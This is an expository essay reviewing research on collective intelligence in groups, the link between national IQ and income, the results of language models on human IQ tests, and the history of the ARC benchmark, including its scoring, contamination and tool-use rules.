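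Researchers tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved matrix puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. The tasks called for different kinds of cooperation. Woolley explains in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that people brainstorm best when they work fairly independently and pool their ideas, whereas people typing into a shared document have to avoid typing over each other.

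The average correlation between scores on the five tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and the second for 18 per cent, which is typical of individual intelligence tests. Each group finished by playing draughts against a computer. A group's c score predicted how well it played (a correlation of 0.52), but its members' average score on an individual intelligence test was not a significant predictor (0.18).

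A second study of 152 groups gave similar results, with the first factor explaining 44 per cent of the variance. This time the final task was to design a house, garage and pool under strict building rules. Individual intelligence correlated with success at 0.33 among 63 people who did the task alone. Among groups, c predicted success, and the members' average intelligence added almost nothing to the prediction.

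Woolley and colleagues then looked for what goes with a high c:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest scorer | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

They measured social sensitivity with a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and say what the person is thinking or feeling. Women did better on it, which seems to explain most of the link between c and the share of women in a group. To measure speaking turns, they had some of the groups wear badges that recorded who was talking. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation had lower c. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

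These correlations don't establish that how a group's members treat each other matters more than how intelligent they are. Even social sensitivity accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in c. Uneven conversation could also result from failure, if the weaker members of a struggling group give up and leave the talking to someone else.

The result for intelligence is also imprecise. In the first study, the correlation between intelligence and c was 0.19, but with only 40 groups the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. Randomly assigned groups also differ less in average intelligence than individuals do. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the average IQs of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only about 9, so there is less variation in ability for the study to detect.

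### Whether the factor is real

Some critics of c argue that there is hardly any general factor, while others argue that there is one but it is just the members' IQ.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They added that even this factor might have nothing to do with working together, because groups that weren't trying would score badly on everything and groups with able members would tend to score well on everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data support neither explanation. The disagreement about effort is partly about definitions, because Woolley counts effort as one of the processes that make a group collectively intelligent.

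The complaint that the factor is weak applies to individual tests as well. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) calculated that c accounts on average for 30 per cent of the variation in each group task, well short of the 50 per cent that some statisticians recommend. The earlier figures of 43 and 44 per cent are higher because they include some variation that belongs to single tasks. But when Rowe gave 85 people an ordinary intelligence test, g also accounted for only 30 per cent, so anyone who rejects c for being weak should also doubt g. And if Turkheimer and Shalizi are right that many overlapping abilities can produce g, we should expect overlapping group skills to produce c.

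In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016) found a general factor in group performance across three studies with 312 people, but the members' own IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no support for the idea that groups with more women do better.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of this conflict. Bates and Gupta used tasks similar to those in ordinary intelligence tests, such as finding missing letters and solving Raven's matrices. On such tasks, one able member can often find the answer and show the others that it is right. An able member helps less when three people are typing into one document. But the choice of tasks can't be the whole explanation, since Woolley's groups also solved matrix puzzles, and their scores correlated at only 0.19 with the members' average on the same kind of puzzle.

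More worryingly, the result depends on who does the research. Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples of groups that had taken such tests. The factor appeared in all 12 samples from Woolley and her collaborators, but all seven from independent researchers partly or completely failed to reproduce it. In one independent study of online groups, scores on the different tasks were almost unrelated. LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, by the same researchers, concludes that performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on how intelligent they are. The independent studies all cast doubt on c, but their researchers don't agree on what should replace it.

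*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest defence of c. It pools 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reports strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. How the group worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's make-up.

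Riedl and colleagues' study answers the objection that the early samples were too small. It is less convincing as independent confirmation, because Woolley and her long-standing collaborator Thomas Malone co-wrote it. Its ranking of causes also calls for caution, since the testing software records what members do during the tasks, and measures of how well a group worked may therefore partly reflect the same successes and failures as its score. Still, the study ranks individual skill above group composition, which gives members' ability a larger role than many readers inferred from the 2010 paper.

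Predictions of later performance don't settle the matter either. Rowe and colleagues found that performance on separate tasks correlated at 0.26 with c and at only 0.06 with members' average IQ. But the 0.06 figure comes from five samples, and nearly all the evidence for the 0.26 figure comes from Woolley's team. Earlier reviews of a much larger literature found a correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and group performance.

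The role of social sensitivity is disputed too. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, scores on the eyes test predict c as well in groups that communicate only by typing as in groups that meet face to face. People who are typing can't see each other's eyes, so the test must reflect something broader than reading faces. It could be an understanding of other people, as Woolley believes, but people with higher IQs also tend to do better on the test.

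Even supporters of c have moved away from the idea of a single factor. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a model with three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) under a general one fitted better than the alternatives, especially for established groups, whose members had had time to learn who knows what. Rowe, Hattie and Munro, in *High-performing teams*, discuss a review by Graf-Drasch and others that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, not for planning or creative work.

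Some groups seem to be better than others at a range of similar tasks. But an employer who used a short group test to predict a team's work over the next year would be relying on a factor that independent researchers have not managed to replicate cleanly.

### National scores and national income

In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that ability matters much more for groups than for individuals. He reports that within a country, a person with one more IQ point earns about 1 per cent more, while a country with one more point of average IQ has an income per person about 6 per cent higher. Compounded over ten points, the difference would be about 10 per cent in a person's wages and about 80 per cent in a country's income per person.

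Jones's explanation is that most of the benefit of a person's ability goes to other people and so doesn't show up in that person's wages. He suggests several ways this could happen. People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use. They are also more likely to support policies that help markets work, and they cooperate more. In 2008 Jones compared decades of experiments using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score.

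His remaining mechanism concerns fragile products, which one mistake can ruin. Suppose ten workers each do one step of a job. If each gets it right 90 per cent of the time, 35 per cent of the products will work. If each gets it right 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent will. A small improvement in each worker's reliability therefore raises the output of working products by about 70 per cent.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the gap between 1 per cent and 6 per cent is poor evidence for them. Two workers in the same town share roads, courts, banks and machinery, so none of these can explain why one earns more than the other, whereas two countries can differ in all of them. If countries with good government have both higher incomes and better schools, the link between scores and income will be steeper across countries than within them, even if nobody's ability benefits anyone else.

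Income could also raise scores. Rich countries can afford more schooling, better food and better protection from disease. If a rich country gives its people five more years of school than a poor one, and each year adds two points, its average score will be ten points higher even if IQ has no effect on income. Muthukrishna and Henrich think the influence runs mainly in this direction, because larger and better-connected societies build up more know-how, which raises their members' scores.

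The national averages are unreliable. Most studies of this kind have used figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. The figures covered 185 countries, but Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Many of the results came from small, unrepresentative samples. The figure for Equatorial Guinea, for example, came from children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but a 2010 systematic review by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues put it at about 82. Even the better estimate can't be taken to show a difference in ability, because nobody has shown that the tests work in the same way in these countries as in Britain, where the norms came from.

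The errors in the national IQ data are not random. If they were, they would normally weaken the correlation with income, and Jones could argue that the true relationship is even stronger. Neighbouring countries tend to have similar incomes, so filling gaps with neighbours' scores helps to create the pattern that the studies then find. Using unusually poor samples from poor countries has the same effect. Jones can also cite a similar pattern in international school tests, which have much better samples, but those tests measure what schools teach, so it is even more likely that national wealth raised the scores. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite the correlation between national IQ and development to support their own account, so the faults in the data weaken that part of their argument too.

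## Giving human intelligence tests to language models

Groups of people solve problems with knowledge they have mostly learned from others, and language models are an extreme case of this. A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Researchers have given these models vocabulary questions, strings of digits and matrix puzzles from human intelligence tests. Some models have scored higher than almost all people on one part of a test and lower than almost all people on another.

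### What a model has learned before the test

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction more likely. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) report that GPT-3 was trained on more than 400 billion words and word parts, or roughly 300 billion words. Someone who read 50,000 words a day for 80 years would read about 1.5 billion, so reading GPT-3's training text would take about 200 lifetimes. Later models were trained on far more text. After this initial training, companies train models further on people's examples of good answers and their ratings of answers.

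A model that defines a rare word correctly has learned the definition from other people, as a child does. But it may also have seen the test question itself. Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a test's puzzles, and its training data included the answers to 30 per cent of them. If it remembers all of those answers and solves 60 per cent of the remaining puzzles, it will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72 per cent. Memory would have added 12 points, which nobody could tell from the score alone.

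Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because people also post reworded questions and explanations of how to solve them. A better check is to write new questions, or to alter old ones so that a remembered answer is wrong.

### A scale without a population

Even with uncontaminated questions, a model can't have an IQ in the ordinary sense, because there is no age group to compare it with. If an examiner used the norms for 85-year-olds instead of those for 25-year-olds, the same answers on matrix puzzles would give the model a higher IQ.

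Psychologists were discussing intelligence tests for machines before language models existed. After IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers IQ tests. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that a small program had already taken some in 2003. It was an undergraduate project with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could continue number series such as 3, 6, 12, 24 and find letters that complete several words. Although it scored the same as random guessing on other kinds of question, its IQ score was above 100 on some tests.

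Nobody thought this program was intelligent. It was good at number series and could do almost nothing else. People who are good at number series usually reason well about other things, so we can learn a good deal about a person from a few series. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that psychologists have refined IQ tests to work for humans, and that these tests leave out important abilities that almost all humans share.

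Detterman could reply that examiners should choose questions that programs can't yet answer. Websites already do this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must type to prove they are human. But reading distorted letters doesn't measure anyone's intelligence, and the designers have to make the letters harder to read whenever machines improve.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argue that there is no such thing as an average machine. Psychologists call an item hard if few people solve it, but a programmer can write a program that solves the hard items and fails the easy ones. A test's correlation with g, the general factor, also depends on the population tested, so a test that correlates strongly with g in humans may not measure anything general in machines.

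They propose defining difficulty mathematically instead, for example by the length of the shortest program that produces a series. This hasn't worked very well. The 2003 program scored slightly better than people on a test of that kind. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), they describe a prototype test for any kind of subject. People did not clearly beat simple learning programs on it, and the researchers concluded that it did not measure intelligence properly.

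Language models can attempt almost any question posed in words, so they are much less narrow than the 2003 program. But the objection about populations applies to them too.

### Wechsler subtests in 2024

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave subtests from the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test to ten models. They turned the questions into written prompts, adding pictures for the six models that could process images. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Four of the models that could process images scored as follows, on scales with a human average of 100:

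| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The researchers could not calculate a full IQ because that requires speed tests, which they could not faithfully give to a model. On Matrix Reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 25th percentile and the other five models scored near the bottom of the scale. All six scored near the bottom at identifying what is missing from a picture.

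The working memory scores show why measurement invariance matters. A person hears a string of digits once and must remember it, while a model still has the digits in its prompt when it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this gave models an advantage on some tests. A person who could read the digits from a card would also score almost perfectly, so GPT-4o's score of 150 is not evidence that it remembers better than people. Other instructions made no sense for a machine. When told to "listen", some models answered that they were listening, or that they could not hear.

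The low perceptual scores are ambiguous too. A model could fail a matrix puzzle because it can't work out the rule or because it can't make out the shapes.

### Analogy puzzles and altered alphabets

Webb and colleagues had already tested reasoning without vision by replacing the shapes in matrix puzzles with digits. The cells in one row might be 1 5, 2 5 and 3 5, and those in the next 2 7, 3 7 and 4 7. If the last row starts with 4 9 and 5 9, the missing cell is 6 9. The puzzles were new but used the same kinds of rule as Raven's matrices. GPT-3, which could not process images, did better on average than 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, though the best student solved every puzzle.

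The same kinds of puzzle tended to be hard for GPT-3 and for the students, which Webb and colleagues saw as a sign of human-like reasoning. But the sizes of the effects differed greatly. In puzzles about combining sets of digits, matching digits sometimes appeared in different positions in each cell. This reduced the odds of a correct answer by about half for the students and by 94 per cent for GPT-3. Fox and Mitchum think recent human generations have learned to match things that are in different positions, and GPT-3 seems to have been much worse at this than its average score suggests.

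GPT-3 also did better than 57 students at letter puzzles. For example, if p q r changes to p q s, f g h should change to f g i. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that such puzzles were too similar to the training text, which is full of the ordinary alphabet, so they tried scrambled alphabets. In an alphabet that begins q m x d r, if q m x changes to q m d, then m x d should change to m x r. People still did well, but GPT models' scores fell sharply.

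Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the scrambled puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which models did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could run code to do the counting solved these puzzles too. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that models can find the rule, but it also suggests that the original scores depended on a familiar alphabet. People needed no such tool, so the altered puzzles had revealed a real difference between people and models.

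### Newer models and new questions

The best evidence on whether these weaknesses remain comes from *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, in which Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote 428 new questions modelled on the Wechsler subtests. Some are far harder than the originals. The human test has strings of up to nine digits, for instance, and the new one has strings of up to 1,600 items. The researchers gave the questions to six of Google's Gemini models. These are the results for the three larger ones:

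| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a word's definition | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Reverse a string of digits | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Balance scales described in words | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Balance scales shown in pictures | 28% | 69% | 97% |
| Complete a visual pattern | 36% | 62% | 80% |
| Find what is missing from a picture | 55% | 63% | 80% |

The two balance tasks use the same kind of algebra, so comparing them is a good way to separate reasoning from vision. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better when the problem was in words, but the gap had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

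Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe visual organisation as "largely stagnant" and suspect a basic limit in how companies build these models, but their results don't support such a strong conclusion. Scores for finding what is missing from a picture improved more slowly than scores on the other visual tasks, but still rose from 55 to 80 per cent. The test used only 49 pictures, so the true figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent. OpenAI's models were similarly uneven in visual reasoning.

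The researchers report no human scores on the new questions, so we can't tell whether 80 per cent is better or worse than most people's scores. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compares models with healthy adults on clinical and experimental tests of vision, and reports profound deficits in the models. However, it tested older models, and even the 2026 results don't cover the newest ones, so the remaining weaknesses may now be smaller.

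The vocabulary results are another reason not to use human norms. The researchers chose increasingly rare words to make the questions harder, but models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones. Their scores were so close to perfect that there was little room for a difference. Still, if an item's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for models, the same total score can mean different things for a person and a model.

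### A general factor among models

Models might have a general factor too. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for one in public results for 591 models on 12 tests of common sense, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66 per cent of the variation, more than is usual in people.

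*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a strong factor, which explains 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and 10 tests. The number of factors is less certain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor, but cites a study that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models in which the average correlation between tests was only 0.56.

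The factor may be stronger in models than in people partly because the tests given to models are longer, and so more reliable, and partly because those tests are more alike. Ilić and Gignac used no spatial tests or matrix puzzles, and two of their three tests of fluid reasoning were mathematics questions. The models may also be too alike. Many models on public sites are adapted from others, and the researchers removed near-copies partly by comparing names, which misses models that came from the same original but have different names.

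A general factor could also arise simply because some models have had more training than others. Text from the internet covers history, law and algebra together, so a model that absorbs more of it should improve at all three. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, then

share explained by the first factor = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Suppose the amount of training accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on each of five tests, and the other influences on each test are unrelated to those on the rest. Every pair of tests will then correlate at 0.8, and the first factor will explain (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5, or 84 per cent, of the total variation. A factor this large can arise without any general ability beyond having absorbed more text. Like norming, it leaves out whatever all the models have learned equally well from the text they share.

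Later models tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adjusted for release date. Among 19 models, the first factor explained 90 per cent of the variation in five tests before the adjustment and 77 per cent after it, so progress over time does not fully explain the factor. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training, so the adjustment doesn't rule out scale as an explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

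Krakauer also found that the factor weakened from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those from the next six months. He thinks this happened because developers had begun to specialise. This is plausible, but there were only seven models in each period, and the factor could also have weakened because the best models' scores were clustered near full marks.

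### Achievement, reasoning and cultural technology

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired in training. They see novelty as the crucial difference, because a system shows intelligence by solving problems it hasn't been prepared for. Their data can't settle the question because most of the tests cover school subjects and general knowledge. The designer of the ARC puzzles tried to test novelty more directly by making puzzles that require as little prior knowledge as possible.

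In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models resemble writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. On this view, giving a model an IQ test is rather like giving one to a library. A high vocabulary score shows that people wrote a lot about words and that the model makes this information easy to retrieve.

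This seems right about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but the comparison with a library works less well for new puzzles. A library can't complete a pattern that nobody has drawn before, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed most of the new patterns it was given, and AI systems have proved new mathematical results. Models may have learned their methods from human writing, but people learn methods from others too, and we still say they reason when they apply those methods to something new. A model can therefore be a cultural technology and also reason. Much of what Farrell and colleagues say about how such technologies change societies would still hold if models do reason.

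In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to a different assumption, that we can rank people and AI systems on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count.

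The weights given to different abilities can greatly change a model's average score. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 141 on verbal comprehension and 58 on perceptual reasoning, a gap that at most 0.2 per cent of people have. If the two count equally, its average is 99.5, almost exactly the human mean. The average is 113 if verbal comprehension counts twice as much, and 86 if perceptual reasoning does. The weights matter much less for most people, because their scores are closer together.

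This is compatible with the general factor among models, a single number that explains most of the differences between them. The factor ranks models against one another on tests that mostly use text, so it may be useful for choosing between two models but can't place either on a scale with people. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues claimed that the positive correlations disappear once perceptual tests are included, but this confuses low scores with uncorrelated ones. Verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.5 across the six models that took both kinds of test, although six models are too few to establish much.

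Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a high IQ score nor a bizarre mistake shows whether an AI system has broad ability. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this proves they are unintelligent. The argument is convincing against judging a system by one test, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If one system does better than another on every task someone cares about, that person can compare them without deciding how to weight the tasks.

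Tools make it even harder to say what a score measures. Krakauer points out that people now use models with search engines and programs that run code, and he compares testing a model without them to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. Human test-takers work without outside help because the norming sample did. Models have no norming sample, so a tester has to decide whether to measure the model with or without its tools.

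## The ARC puzzles: a test built to discount prior knowledge

A person and a language model can get the same test score after very different amounts of preparation. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a fair comparison has to take that preparation into account. He proposed a formula for doing so and published a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which people should be able to solve with almost no learned knowledge. AI systems did badly on the puzzles for years, but the best systems now solve nearly all of them, as well as those in two later versions of the test.

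### Counting the cost of a skill

Chollet's main example of a misleading skill is chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a program would need general abilities such as planning and learning to beat the best players, because people use those abilities to play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and researchers learned very little about human thought from it. In Chollet's view, developers can produce skill at almost any task by building knowledge of it into the system or giving the system unlimited practice, and neither method necessarily makes the system better at anything else.

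He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Slightly simplified, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

- Value is how much we care about the task.
- Skill is how well the system does the task after practising.
- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how much the final test differs from the practice. It is 0 if the simplest method that works in practice also works in the test.
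- Prior knowledge is how much of a good solution the system contained before it practised.
- Experience is how much useful new information the system received while practising.

Chollet measures difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task has 1,000 characters. If someone starting from the unpractised system would need to write only 800 characters to produce that program, the system's prior knowledge is 0.2.

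Here are three invented systems that all reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5:

| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| System C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

System A is twice as intelligent as system B because it needed less practice to become equally good. System C hardly practised at all, but its designers had built most of the answer into it. Its true result would probably be even lower, because having most of the answer built in makes the test less novel for it.

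An ordinary test would give all three the same score. Unlike norming, Chollet's formula discounts even the private tuition that one child gets and another doesn't. If two pupils do equally well, the formula rates the one who had less help as more intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. Chollet doesn't claim more than that, since he offers his definition as useful, not as the only correct one. A bigger problem is that nobody can apply the formula, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and nobody can list everything that a person or a language model knows.

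Chollet tried to write puzzles that require the same small amount of knowledge from everyone and allow very little practice. If he succeeded, the number of correct answers would show how efficiently each test-taker learns.

### One small puzzle

The designers of culture-fair tests had much the same hope, but Chollet also listed the knowledge that his puzzles assume. The list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with a few basic assumptions, which they largely share with other primates:

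- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In the original version, people and machines had three attempts to get every cell right. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things.

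Here is an invented example, much smaller than most real ARC puzzles. Letters stand for colours, dots for empty cells, and a slash starts a new row.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R R R · / · · · · / · · · B | B B B · / · · · · / · · · · |
| Second example | Y · G G / · · G G / · · · · | · · Y Y / · · Y Y / · · · · |
| Test | O O · · / · · P · / · P P P | ? |

The rule that fits both examples is that the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which then disappears. In the first example a red bar turns blue and a blue cell disappears. Two other rules would fit that example but not the second. One is that red always becomes blue, but the second example has no red in it. The other is that the shape in the top left corner takes the colour of the other shape, but in the second example the shape in that corner disappears. In the test grid the purple shape has four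 cells and the orange one has two, so the answer is an orange shape where the purple one was: · · · · / · · O · / · O O O.

This takes no factual knowledge, but the test-taker has to see that the red bar and the green square play the same role, although they differ in colour, shape and position. Fox and Mitchum think recent generations have learned this kind of matching. If they are right, Chollet's list leaves out one of the most useful skills people bring to his puzzles.

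### From grids to games

Chollet's evidence that people could solve the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, came from only three people, all with high IQs. Each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that the scores predicted anything else, and that the 1,000 puzzles might be similar enough for a program to find shortcuts.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the later history. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5 per cent, and at the end of that year OpenAI's o3 model made another large gain by reasoning at length before it answered.

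The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules, and people need about five minutes for each instead of 30 seconds. More than 400 untrained people helped check that the puzzles were solvable.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Chollet suggested something similar in 2019, when he wrote that a better test would let people and machines try out their ideas and would count how much feedback they needed. The format also resembles dynamic testing with graded hints, except that the help comes from the game instead of a teacher.

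The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation later switched to a middling player among those who finished the level, which is easier to match. As with IQ, the score depends on the comparison group.

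The best results have changed as follows. The recent figures come from ARC Prize's results page, and the 2025 figure comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

| Version | Early result | Best result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Opus 4.6, at release) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

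All three versions are now largely solved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 91.25 per cent, even though programs have to run offline. The best contest entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent.

Costs have varied even more than scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The 2025 contest winner spent $0.20 on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Games are much more expensive. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent in September 2026 at a cost of nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human players roughly $20 a game.

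But Chollet's formula doesn't divide by dollars or moves. Counting moves shows how much experience a system needed within the game, but leaves out everything it learned beforehand.

### Practice puzzles by the million

Chollet warned in 2019 that a test of intelligence fails if developers can generate unlimited practice material. He thought his own puzzles were fairly safe, because people had written most of them by hand and each was different. Keeping some of them secret also helped prevent models from being trained on the test puzzles themselves. Language models later became able to write new puzzles in the same style. A developer can now have a model write puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles will resemble something the model has practised.

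The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a grid of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colours for the numbers, and nobody had told the model about them or mentioned ARC. This is convincing evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its scores.

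Two small systems show how hard it is to tell from a score where a skill came from. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained only on ARC puzzles, for about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, as many as some language models trained on much of the internet, but only 17 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built without a neural network. It uses pattern detectors they wrote by hand, based on Core Knowledge, and it solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The Cognizant model resembles system B in the invented example and the hand-built program resembles system C, yet their ARC-AGI-2 scores are only four points apart.

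For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, and harder. It also leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, because it has shown that a program can get 100 per cent on them by replaying human players' moves.

### Memory and outside help

People who take an intelligence test may not ask for help, and the foundation tried to apply a similar rule to models. Engineers can write software around a model that tells it how to explore a game or what to record, and some of the resulting skill belongs to the engineers. Opus 4.6 scored 0 on a variant of one game without such software and 97.1 per cent with software from a team at Duke University. It scored 0 on another game with or without the software.

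The rule is harder to apply to memory. In the foundation's standard set-up, a model can keep its own notes from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older moves. Chollet replied, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that testers may not use software made for the benchmark but may use general settings available to every customer, provided that they report the settings and the cost.

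This seems the right place to draw the line, because a model that keeps its own reasoning isn't getting help from anyone, and a person who forgot most of their thoughts after each move would do badly too. At its maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 98.6 per cent when it could keep its reasoning. Preserving the reasoning can also change the ranking of models. In the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3 per cent, but GPT-6.2 Astra gets 100 per cent when its reasoning is preserved.

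Some contest entries adjust their own parameters to the examples in each puzzle before answering. This learning during the test is also legitimate, because Chollet wanted to measure skill acquisition from a handful of examples.

### The untrained human

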